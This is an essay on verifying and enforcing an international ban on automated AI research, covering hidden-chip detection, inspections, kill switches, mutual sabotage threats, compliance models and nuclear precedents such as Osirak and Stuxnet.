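Finding hidden chips should get easier with time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they have to hunt for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden chips will gradually fail or become obsolete. The first year or two would therefore be the most dangerous, so intelligence agencies should start counting chips before anyone signs.

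A cheater could also spread its chips over many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and his co-authors work, has studied secret training runs of this kind. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make such a run highly unlikely to stay secret. This is less reassuring about research agents, because they can work in small groups and exchange little more than text.

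### People who might talk

A secret site needs people to build, supply and guard it, and some of them may object to its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, though Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see this as paying their citizens to betray them. Their draft treaty instead offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting a breach, and treats retaliation as a breach also. These protections would most help people who could leave the country.

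Intelligence agencies can look for researchers as well as buildings. A dozen well-known scientists who stop publishing and have no obvious employer are worth asking about. The draft treaty would let inspectors monitor where such people work and interview them. It also cites a center that several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Interviewers would have trouble telling who was lying. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts, or search offices and computers with a warrant from an international judge. Both methods would work better against a rogue company than against a government running its own secret project.

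Automation makes people a less useful source of information about secret projects, because fewer people know about each one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it within 60 days is about 56%, compared with about 3% for 20 people. The real figures could easily be lower, since a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. A laboratory that replaced its scientists with AI systems would also lose the people who best understood what it was doing, and the remaining electricians and guards might believe they worked at a bank's data center.

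But automation also makes the project more dependent on chips, since a cheater who wants more research labor has to obtain, power and cool more hardware. Governments can also monitor AI systems much more closely than they could ethically monitor scientists, although only on chips they know about. On balance, automation shifts the search from people to hardware, which helps in finding a large automated research project but does little to help find a small one, particularly if capable models come to run on consumer hardware.

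### Inspections at short notice

A satellite image or an informant can give grounds for suspicion, but inspectors eventually have to go inside the facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred members from cheating, or governments may have thought an accusation would do too much political damage or reveal how they had learned of a violation. The record fits either explanation, so it offers little evidence that the procedure would work in a crisis.

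An AI agreement could require a few such visits every year at randomly chosen industrial sites. A request for a visit would then look less like an accusation, and inspectors would get practice.

The draft treaty borrows the challenge inspection but weakens it by requiring the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Letting a single party order an inspection would be better. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country would prevent the worst harassment.

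Other parts of the design are sensible. The host has 24 hours to open the site, during which foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. In a day the host could erase files and invent a story, but it could hardly remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment unseen. The inspectors would come from a list that both the accuser and the accused had approved.

### How much time the parties have

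Even a breach that everyone can see is dangerous if they see it too late. The agreement protects the other parties only if

> detection + confirmation + decision + action < time the violator needs for a decisive lead

Detection is the time from the start of the forbidden work until someone notices it. Confirmation includes the inspection. Action ends when the work stops, which may be well after someone orders it to stop.

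Suppose nobody notices the violation for 60 days. At the tenfold speedup in the earlier illustration, the violator makes 600 days of ordinary progress in that time, or about 20 months. At a twofold speedup, it makes about four months. Its rivals make two months of progress over the same period, so the violator's lead grows by about 18 months at the tenfold speedup and about two months at the twofold speedup.

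The time available is therefore the decisive lead divided by the speedup minus one. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead is. If it were two years, a violator would need about 81 days at a tenfold speedup and two years at a twofold speedup. The draft treaty allows six days for explanations and notice of an inspection. With a week on site, four days to decide and three to shut the work down, the total would be 80 days, including the 60 for detection. At a tenfold speedup, that would leave the parties one day to spare. Halving the detection time would save 30 days, while halving the time for all the later steps would save 10.

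This arithmetic holds the speedup constant. Progress might accelerate as each generation of AI improved on the last, which would leave less time to respond. But a hidden project would have far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, which would slow it down, perhaps a great deal.

Estimates of how long a recursion would take differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja state that most projections give months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They attribute a much shorter estimate of days to weeks to David Abecassis of MIRI. His essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond, but it does not contain the figure of days to weeks. Neither essay derives its estimate.

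If only days to weeks are available, most of the methods in this section are too slow. The six days of explanations and notice could use up all of that time, and whistleblowers would help only if they came forward before the research began. Verification would have to stop the chips automatically or detect preparations for the research. Abecassis prefers detecting preparations and recommends drawing the red line much earlier, for instance at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

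If a recursion would take months to reach superintelligence, the parties can rely on monthly accounts and challenge inspections, provided someone notices the breach within the first few weeks. If it would take years, even annual inspections and slow diplomacy may be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, and argue that the same transparency measures would help states enforce earlier red lines.

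Negotiators could gain time on either estimate by making any undeclared data center a breach, whatever its chips are doing. A large site takes months to build and equip, and satellites have the best chance of finding it during construction. Inspectors who found it then could act before the first agent started work. This rule would not help against a party that secretly converted an existing building or switched a declared site to forbidden research overnight.

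### Deciding that a breach occurred

Because the United States and China could each veto a finding by the Executive Council, in practice they would judge for themselves whether a party had broken the agreement. Under the draft treaty, each would run its own verification effort and receive, unfiltered, everything the treaty's technical body learned.

A workable compromise would separate establishing the facts from choosing a response. Inspectors would report what they found, for example that a building contained 9,000 undeclared chips, and no government could block the report. Each party could then choose from a list of responses that all parties had agreed in advance for that kind of finding. Refusing to let inspectors in would also count as a finding. The parties might still argue about whether a person had really directed a project, but much less about whether a building contained undeclared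 chips.

False alarms would be common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A detection method that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would flag 100 to 300 innocent sites, compared with 20 inspections a year in any one country. Inspectors would therefore need a second kind of evidence, such as missing chips or an informant, before most visits. Until inspectors had been inside a site, the parties should take only measures against it that they could quickly reverse.

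An innocent country should get a prompt public statement that the inspectors found nothing, and perhaps compensation for lost business. A party that repeatedly raised false alarms could lose some of its right to order inspections. An inspection could still expose a secret military site that has nothing to do with AI. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that this is a general problem in verifying AI agreements. Providing more assurance may expose strategic information, but protecting that information leaves doubts that opponents at home can use to demand still more assurance.

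### Remedies

Consultation is the least burdensome response. The draft treaty gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and longer to explain it. This suits a case where a laboratory has a gap in its records. When the concern is a suspected hidden site, consultation mainly warns the people running it, so the parties should be able to go straight to an inspection.

The other parties could also suspend their side of the agreement. But if they ran automated research themselves, they would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that feared losing control of AI would gain nothing from a second automated research project. It would usually make more sense to suspend what the violator gets from the agreement, such as chip deliveries and protection from sabotage. The draft also lets the council demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call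 for sanctions.

Throttling chips is useful while the facts are unclear. The draft would allow the technical body to limit how fast chips calculate or exchange data, and to order them powered off if it could not verify what they were doing. A site running at a tenth of its normal speed could still serve some customers, and would lose little more than time if the suspicion proved false. For now, inspectors would have to enforce these limits in person. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to build chips with controls that could resist tampering by a capable government.

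A joint kill switch would go further. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they compared. The simplest kind cuts the power, which is practical if the chips are in a few large buildings. But the host government could expel the inspectors before they reached the switch, so the other side would want a way to stop the chips remotely.

The draft treaty allows for controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention two arrangements that they left out of the draft. Each side could install a device in the other's clusters that could permanently disable them. Alternatively, manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip so that it worked only while several governments kept renewing its license. The license is harder to defeat than a shutdown signal,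 because a violator that blocked a renewal would disable its own chips. The lock would also affect chips that a party had diverted to a secret site, unless the party's engineers removed it, but not the millions of chips already in use.

If chips needed a new license every 30 days, a violator could keep working for up to 30 days after the others had decided to stop it. At a tenfold speedup, it could make ten months of ordinary progress in that time. A one-day license would reduce this to ten days of progress, but a broken communications link could then shut down a whole country's AI services by the next morning.

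The parties would also have to decide who may use the switch. A violator could block its use if both parties had to agree, but if either could act alone, each could cripple part of the other's economy in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. So could a hacker who stole the right keys. One compromise would let either party pause a single site for 72 hours, a few times a year. The site would restart automatically unless inspectors had confirmed a breach or the host had kept them out. Both parties would have to agree to disable chips permanently. A government might accept a switch with these limits because a false alarm would shut down one site for at most three days.

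An off-switch can't stop a hidden site whose chips have no locks. If its government ignores sanctions and refuses to admit inspectors, the only option left is sabotage, which the draft treaty allows as a last resort. The threat of sabotage may discourage cheating, but carrying it out may not end the work. Attackers have to know where the site is. Abecassis notes that developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to the last good copy. In the war games he has seen, neither cyberattacks nor military strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. If an attack only delays the project, the parties still have to find another way to stop it.

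### Countries that never signed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the leading developers, but others would eventually reach their level. Scher and colleagues guess that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest country would catch up within a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to declare chips or admit inspectors. A member could also secretly move its forbidden research to one of these countries.

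MIRI would rely mainly on denying chips to countries outside the agreement. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, the memory they need and the machines that manufacture them. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, a country outside the coalition would find it virtually impossible to build a modern supply chain, and its existing chips would wear out. The coalition would also check that nobody outside was renting its members' chips for forbidden work.

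This strategy is better suited to preventing large training runs than to preventing automated research. At the prices Scher and colleagues give for 2025, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford if they found a seller. They would also need a capable model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* doubts AI companies could protect their models from a well-resourced state, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Progress outside the coalition could slowly reduce the number of chips needed, although MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to erase the coalition's advantage.

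MIRI also wants to make membership attractive. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and import bans on their AI services. The treaty's ban on assisting forbidden research would also cover work in other countries, and scientists who moved abroad to do such work would risk arrest. The coalition would offer former AI developers paid work in safer fields, so that other countries would have to pay more to hire them.

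These measures would probably persuade most countries with many advanced chips, since they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. They would work less well against a government willing to be poor and isolated. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model for such cases, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. If a holdout kept going, MIRI proposes escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. The members would then be using force to impose a rule the country had never accepted, without inspectors on the ground to check their suspicions.

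## Whether the threat of sabotage helps or hinders an agreement

MIRI's draft treaty reserves force for parties that cheat and countries that never sign. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to threaten force before any agreement exists, because they think the threat would lead rivals to negotiate. A state that wants inspections should build up its means of sabotage if they are right, but should start by showing restraint if the threat hinders an agreement.

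### The leverage argument

Hendrycks and Khoja write that governments will not hurry to build verification "without a strong cause." The threat of sabotage gives them one by making life without an agreement worse. A state that races under the threat has to expect attacks and divert money and time from research to protecting its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think this burden would be heavy at present, because security at most laboratories is lax, the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years. A government in this position might prefer an agreement that lets each side watch the other.

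A state that threatens sabotage can also offer to hold back in return for inspections, which gives even a reluctant rival a reason to open its laboratories. Once the parties have an agreement, the ability to disable a project becomes the means of enforcing it, because no court can make a great power switch off a data center.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes how the threat of sabotage could lead to an agreement, although he doubts that it would. China would expect to do badly in a world that the United States dominated, so it would both race and threaten sabotage. The United States would then have to either risk Chinese strikes or negotiate a slower pace for both countries. It would negotiate if it thought war would be worse than slowing down.

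Each link in this chain is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if all of them do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the first link and points out that China would lose its standing if it fell far behind in capability, not if the United States merely reached some threshold a week earlier. A government that expects to stay close behind therefore has little reason to risk a war, so the threat is most believable from a state that expects to fall far behind.

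### Whether anyone would believe it

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). According to the critique, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Nor would either have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack.

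This seems to contradict what Hendrycks and Khoja say about vulnerability, partly because the two sides are talking about different targets. A capable state could probably wreck one enormous data center, but it would find it much harder to stop a country's AI research. A developer that kept a copy of its model could restart the work elsewhere, and even a recursion with 10,000 copies would not need an enormous site. RAND's argument is stronger unless the forbidden research can run only in a handful of places. MIRI's David Abecassis adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have.

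Mueller also argues, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that attacks small enough to conceal or deny may not achieve much. But an attack large enough to cripple the American or Chinese AI industry would be unmistakable, and the victim would have nuclear weapons. A state can therefore most credibly threaten the kind of sabotage that is least likely to stop a determined rival.

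Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that a believable threat would change anyone's mind. A state loses its AI program whether it halts the program itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could be useful without stopping a race, since it could steer a rival away from especially dangerous methods such as a recursion. This reply works better for a ban on automated research than for a general halt, because a state that gives up only automated research keeps the rest of its AI program, while defying the ban would put the whole program at risk of sabotage.

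### The circle, and some ways out of it

Abecassis raises the objection most relevant to verification, which is that a threat of sabotage needs a line the threatening state can monitor. If that state needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, it can't rely on the threat to obtain them, because the threat won't work until the inspections are in place. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

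Laboratories also automate their research a little at a time, which makes the line harder to monitor. In the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling compares such "salami tactics" to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and his parents never find a good moment to object. A laboratory that removes one human approval step each month would pose the same problem.

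Abecassis considers whether a state could extract inspections by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or sites unrelated to AI. He knows of no precedent for this. States would have reason to resist such blackmail, and anything they disclosed under it would need very careful checking. This approach would also abandon the most attractive feature of MAIM, that a state with no dangerous project has nothing to fear.

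Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with whatever spies can find out. A vague threat of sabotage based on espionage might lead to the first inspections, which would make a more precise red line possible, and so on. I see no logical flaw in this, but whether it works depends on what the spies can see.

They might notice a laboratory moving a large share of its chips to internal work, but they would need to read its logs and messages to learn who chose the experiments.

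A state could also threaten sabotage if a rival refuses inspections. Anyone can tell whether a government has let inspectors in, so the circularity disappears, but this kind of threat is harder to use. Schelling separates deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from "compellence," which makes an opponent do something. A state that deters can wait indefinitely for the opponent to move first, while a state that compels has to set a deadline and be ready to act when it passes. Its demand is also less clear than "do nothing," because "open your laboratories" leaves open how many, how often and for how long. A government that admits inspectors under threat can't be sure that the other state won't demand its chips next.

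Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states that try to coerce others get what they demand only about a third of the time. The disputes behind that figure did not concern AI, so it is a poor guide to the exact odds, but it is a reason to doubt any plan for inspections that relies mainly on threats.

Slower pressure, such as withholding supplies, may work better than threatening sabotage. In June 1945, French troops occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans warned their allies not to try to dislodge them. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and Schelling reports that this worked. A state could similarly withhold chips until a rival accepts inspections. It wouldn't need to know which laboratory is automating its research, and it could resume deliveries at any time. However, the French army depended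 completely on American supplies, while a rival that can make or smuggle enough chips doesn't depend on those deliveries.

### A hair trigger

Even a threat that worked most of the time could be too dangerous to accept. The RAND critique warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and may mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. This would give the state a reason to finish quickly and its rivals a reason to attack early.

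Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself. Poor information and sudden advances would tempt governments to attack with or without a doctrine. MAIM would at least add agreed steps of escalation and regular talks about what each side finds intolerable. They are right that critics should not compare MAIM with a world in which no government is tempted to attack.

The threat of sabotage can still add to the danger. To make it believable, a state has to find targets, break into its rival's networks and show that it is willing to use what it has planted there. To the rival, these steps look much like preparations for a surprise attack. No historical case is close enough to settle whether a race with an announced threat is more dangerous than a race without one.

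They also defend vagueness, arguing that laws often constrain behavior with undefined words such as "reasonable" and that tax law, which avoids such words, is unusually fragile. Schelling gives them some support. An unclear commitment invites small violations, but a country can make these less tempting by sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. Mueller notes that an explicit red line strengthens a threat but also shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

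This applies to a rival looking for a way to misbehave, but vagueness is much less useful with one that is willing to comply and wants to know what would keep it safe.

### Threats need assurances

Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it carries the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, says more generally that the victim must believe the harm depends on what he does, since the prospect of certain death gives him nothing to decide. An opponent who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. For AI, that would mean racing to finish before the sabotage comes.

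Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise of restraint less credible, a problem Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma." The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes targets who feel "damned if they do and damned if they don't." A state that has hidden malicious software throughout a rival's data centers has made its threat very believable, but it has also given the rival good reason to doubt that signing a treaty would make the software go away. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of such promises to a state's power and its reputation for restraint, and a state can't acquire that reputation in the middle of a crisis.

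Hendrycks and Khoja explain in some detail how a state should escalate against a rival that races, but they say much less about what it should promise a rival that complies. This is a larger gap than the missing red line, because the leverage argument works only if a government can protect itself from sabotage by opening its laboratories to inspection.

### A simple model of compliance

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers in arbitrary units. It describes a state that has signed the ban and is considering a secret breach. The state complies if

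> R ≥ (1 − q)V − qL

where R is the value of complying, V is the value of a breach that succeeds, L is the loss from a breach that fails, and q is the chance that the other parties both detect the breach and stop it. Let R be 40, V be 100 and L be 20. If q is 0.5, the breach is worth 50 − 10 = 40, the same as compliance. The other parties therefore need q to be at least 0.5.

Since q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the response works, neither is enough alone. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of breaches but the parties can stop only 40% of those they detect. Then q is 0.36, the breach is worth about 57, and the state cheats. If detection and response were equally good, each would have to succeed about 71% of the time to deter cheating. Better cyberweapons could make the response more effective, but would not help detect the breach.

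Rearranging the condition gives the level of q that the parties need:

> q ≥ (V − R) ÷ (V + L)

A threat of wider punishment raises L. If L rises from 20 to 80, the required q falls from one half to one third. Raising R from 40 to 60 has the same effect. In this example, 20 units of reward do as much as 60 units of punishment because a compliant state always receives the reward, while a cheat suffers the penalty only if the others stop it. Governments that can offer trade, chips or shared research may therefore gain more by offering them than by making a larger threat.

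Punishment makes even less difference when the gain from a successful breach is very large. If that gain were 1,000, the parties would need q to be about 0.94, and raising L to 80 would lower that only to 0.89. Abecassis similarly objects that a state which believes its survival is at stake would not give up for fear of a delay.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to work by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to think the prize is smaller. He doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody could test such a strike in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state would still have its deterrent after a rival's breakthrough. But compliance depends on how large leaders believe the prize is, and company executives have strong commercial reasons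 to tell them it is vast.

The value of complying also depends on what the other side is doing. If a state suspects that its rival is secretly cheating, compliance may be worth only 10 to it, and the required q rises to 0.75. Good inspections therefore both deter the state under inspection and reassure the state that sent the inspectors.

### Declarations as target lists

Openness can also give rivals information that would be useful in an attack, a risk the model has so far left out. Rivals learn from a declaration where the chips are, and they can learn from an inspection how a site gets its power and cooling.

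Suppose this information raises a strike's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and a successful strike costs the state 50. The added cost is

> chance of an attack × rise in the chance of success × cost of a successful strike

If a compliant state has a 0.1 chance of being attacked, its expected loss from openness is 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 10. Subtracting these losses from R raises the required q from 0.5 to about 0.52 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

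Suppose inspectors detect 80% of breaches and the response works 70% of the time, so q is 0.56. With the same inspectors and penalty, the state complies when the chance of an attack is 0.1 and cheats when it is 0.5. It switches from complying to cheating when the chance reaches 0.36.

The same figures show when the threat would persuade a government to sign. A government that keeps its sites secret and has a 0.5 chance of being attacked expects to lose 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10. If it signs and opens its sites but the chance of an attack stays at 0.5, its expected loss doubles to 20, so the threat is a reason not to sign. If signing cuts the chance to 0.1, its expected loss is only 4. Because openness doubles a strike's chance of success in this example, signing makes the government safer only if Schelling's assurance cuts the chance of an attack by more than half.

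The doubling is probably too pessimistic for missile strikes on the largest data centers, because satellites can already locate them. It is more realistic for cyberattacks, where knowing a site's networks could help an attacker a great deal, and for small sites that nobody would otherwise have found. The parties could reduce the risk by leaving wiring plans and network maps out of the declarations when inspectors don't need them.

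### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a fuller model around the same conflict. One state can secretly arm, and another can monitor it and respond with anything from an arms buildup to an invasion. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring reveals it with probability τ. A deal deters the first state from cheating in secret if

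> δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict and arming, G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one under punishment, k is the cost of trying to arm, and δ discounts the next period. The left side is the reward that a cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet.

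The second condition protects the monitored state. What the monitoring state learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these two conditions the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the monitoring state is too dangerous for the monitored state.

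Their most surprising result is that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A government could allow more inspection until its rival was satisfied, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. On this account, inspections can overcome distrust if they are safe to accept, so distrust is not what prevents arms control. The result assumes that a state makes only modest progress toward new arms in any one period, which gives its rival time to react. A very fast recursion might not allow that time.

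The history they examine fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in docks that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection if the French found out. Openness can therefore be dangerous even for a state with nothing illegal to hide. Their cases also include Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors before the 2003 war.

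The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed much narrower access, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. Some violations could have gone undetected, but both sides found the arrangement acceptable.

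Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about doing the same for AI. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' book, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors of an AI model might learn a great deal about a country's armed forces, while inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little. Vaynman and Volpe would give up on controlling AI itself and have a cartel of leading states and companies keep military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones.

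Their argument is strongest against a treaty that tries to control military uses of AI. Under a ban on automated research, inspectors would only have to find out who directs research at a limited number of laboratories, not separate military from civilian work. That should reduce the trade-off somewhat, but some of it remains because the research in those laboratories is among the most valuable information either country has.

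### Pledges and resilience

Mazarr proposes dropping the threat altogether. Under his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and make its infrastructure and society much harder to disrupt. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, but MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order.

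Mazarr's proposal rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will give one country total control. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is consistent with a gradual path, but people were still directing much of that research, so the estimate is weak evidence about what would happen once they stopped directing it. If Mazarr is right, a country would gain less from a successful breach, and an agreement would be easier to keep but also less necessary.

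The pledge would supply the assurance that MAIM lacks, although Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Verification would be harder because of the measures meant to protect the AI industry, which include "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of it. A laboratory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could split them among 100 sites, each with cooling equipment no more conspicuous than a supermarket's. The laboratory would then be hard to destroy with missiles. If the government also kept the locations secret, inspectors would struggle to match the laboratory's chips to the factory records, and a hidden recursion would look like prudent defense. Mueller observes more generally that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

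Some kinds of resilience are compatible with inspections. A government could declare every site and still guard it, defend it against hackers, keep spare capacity and improve its ability to identify attackers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. An agreement could permit these measures while forbidding concealment.

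However, hardened sites would be harder to stop if their owner cheated. If hardening lowered the chance of an effective response in the model from 0.7 to 0.5, with detection still at 0.8, q would fall to 0.4, which is too low even for a state with no fear of being attacked. The parties would need a substitute for sabotage, such as chip licenses that expire or a joint off-switch. Neither is ready yet, so a policy of only pledges and resilience would for now leave sanctions as almost the only way to enforce the ban.

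### When the threat would help

The threat is most likely to help if the governments making it promise not to attack any site that its owner has declared and kept open to inspectors, and reserve sabotage for hidden sites and those that shut inspectors out. Declaring a site would then be safer than hiding it. This would also limit sabotage to the cases where the parties have the fewest alternatives, since inspectors at a declared site could at least order the power off.

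A promise like this has to come with the threat, not years later, and the state making it has to say exactly which disclosures would be enough. It would be more believable from a government that had already passed up an opportunity to attack. It would also work only if other governments could find at least some hidden sites, because otherwise hiding would still be safer. If leaders think a successful recursion would give them permanent dominance, even a well-designed threat might not be enough.

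A promise not to attack AI facilities would be hardest to believe during a conflict over something other than AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, whatever its laboratories were doing. Each could then use the other's declarations under the agreement to help choose targets. Before signing, a government would have to judge how likely such a war is, and inspections would not help it do so.

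## What attacks on nuclear programs did to inspections

Nuclear history offers a rough test of Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the threat of sabotage would push rivals toward inspections. Iraq and Iran both had inspectors visiting their declared nuclear sites when other states sabotaged or bombed those sites. The inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body whose checks on whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons are called "safeguards." If attacks create leverage, the inspectors should have learned more afterwards, or at least no less.

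### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors visited regularly, and French technicians worked at the site. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), a reposted op-ed, argues that the inspectors and technicians would probably have noticed any serious attempt to divert fuel or make plutonium for a bomb. It cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found the reactor poorly designed for that purpose. Even if Iraq had cheated undetected, it might not have made enough plutonium for one bomb until well into the 1990s.

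Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarizes her findings, describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the strike as drifting, with little steady political support for a weapon. Afterwards Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

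The IAEA kept inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s, so it formally lost no access. But Iraq ran its secret program outside the declarations, partly in other buildings of the same nuclear complex. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in The American Conservative, recounts that UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised at how extensive the program was. Counting inspectors' visits would miss this kind of damage. A government whose AI laboratory had been bombed might similarly keep its other declared data centers open to inspectors and restart the forbidden research somewhere else.

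Defenders of the strike can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route gives them some support. Saddam might also have started a secret program without the strike, since he was at war with Iran. The evidence that the attack drove the work into secrecy therefore seems stronger than the evidence about whether it brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can also give the attacker a false sense of security just as the program goes underground.

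### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2015 deal

The Stuxnet worm, which reporters have traced to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran removed about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010. Inspectors kept their access, and IAEA cameras recorded workers carrying the machines out, so outsiders learned about the damage partly through the inspections. Iran may not have known it was under attack until security researchers identified the worm in summer 2010.

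Inspectors' access in Iran was fairly narrow even before the sabotage. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors go beyond declared facilities, only from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Sabotage made Iran more suspicious of the inspectors and did not persuade it to resume applying the protocol. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and in August 2012 explosives cut the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, then told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He considered it suspicious that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit to Fordow within hours of the explosion.

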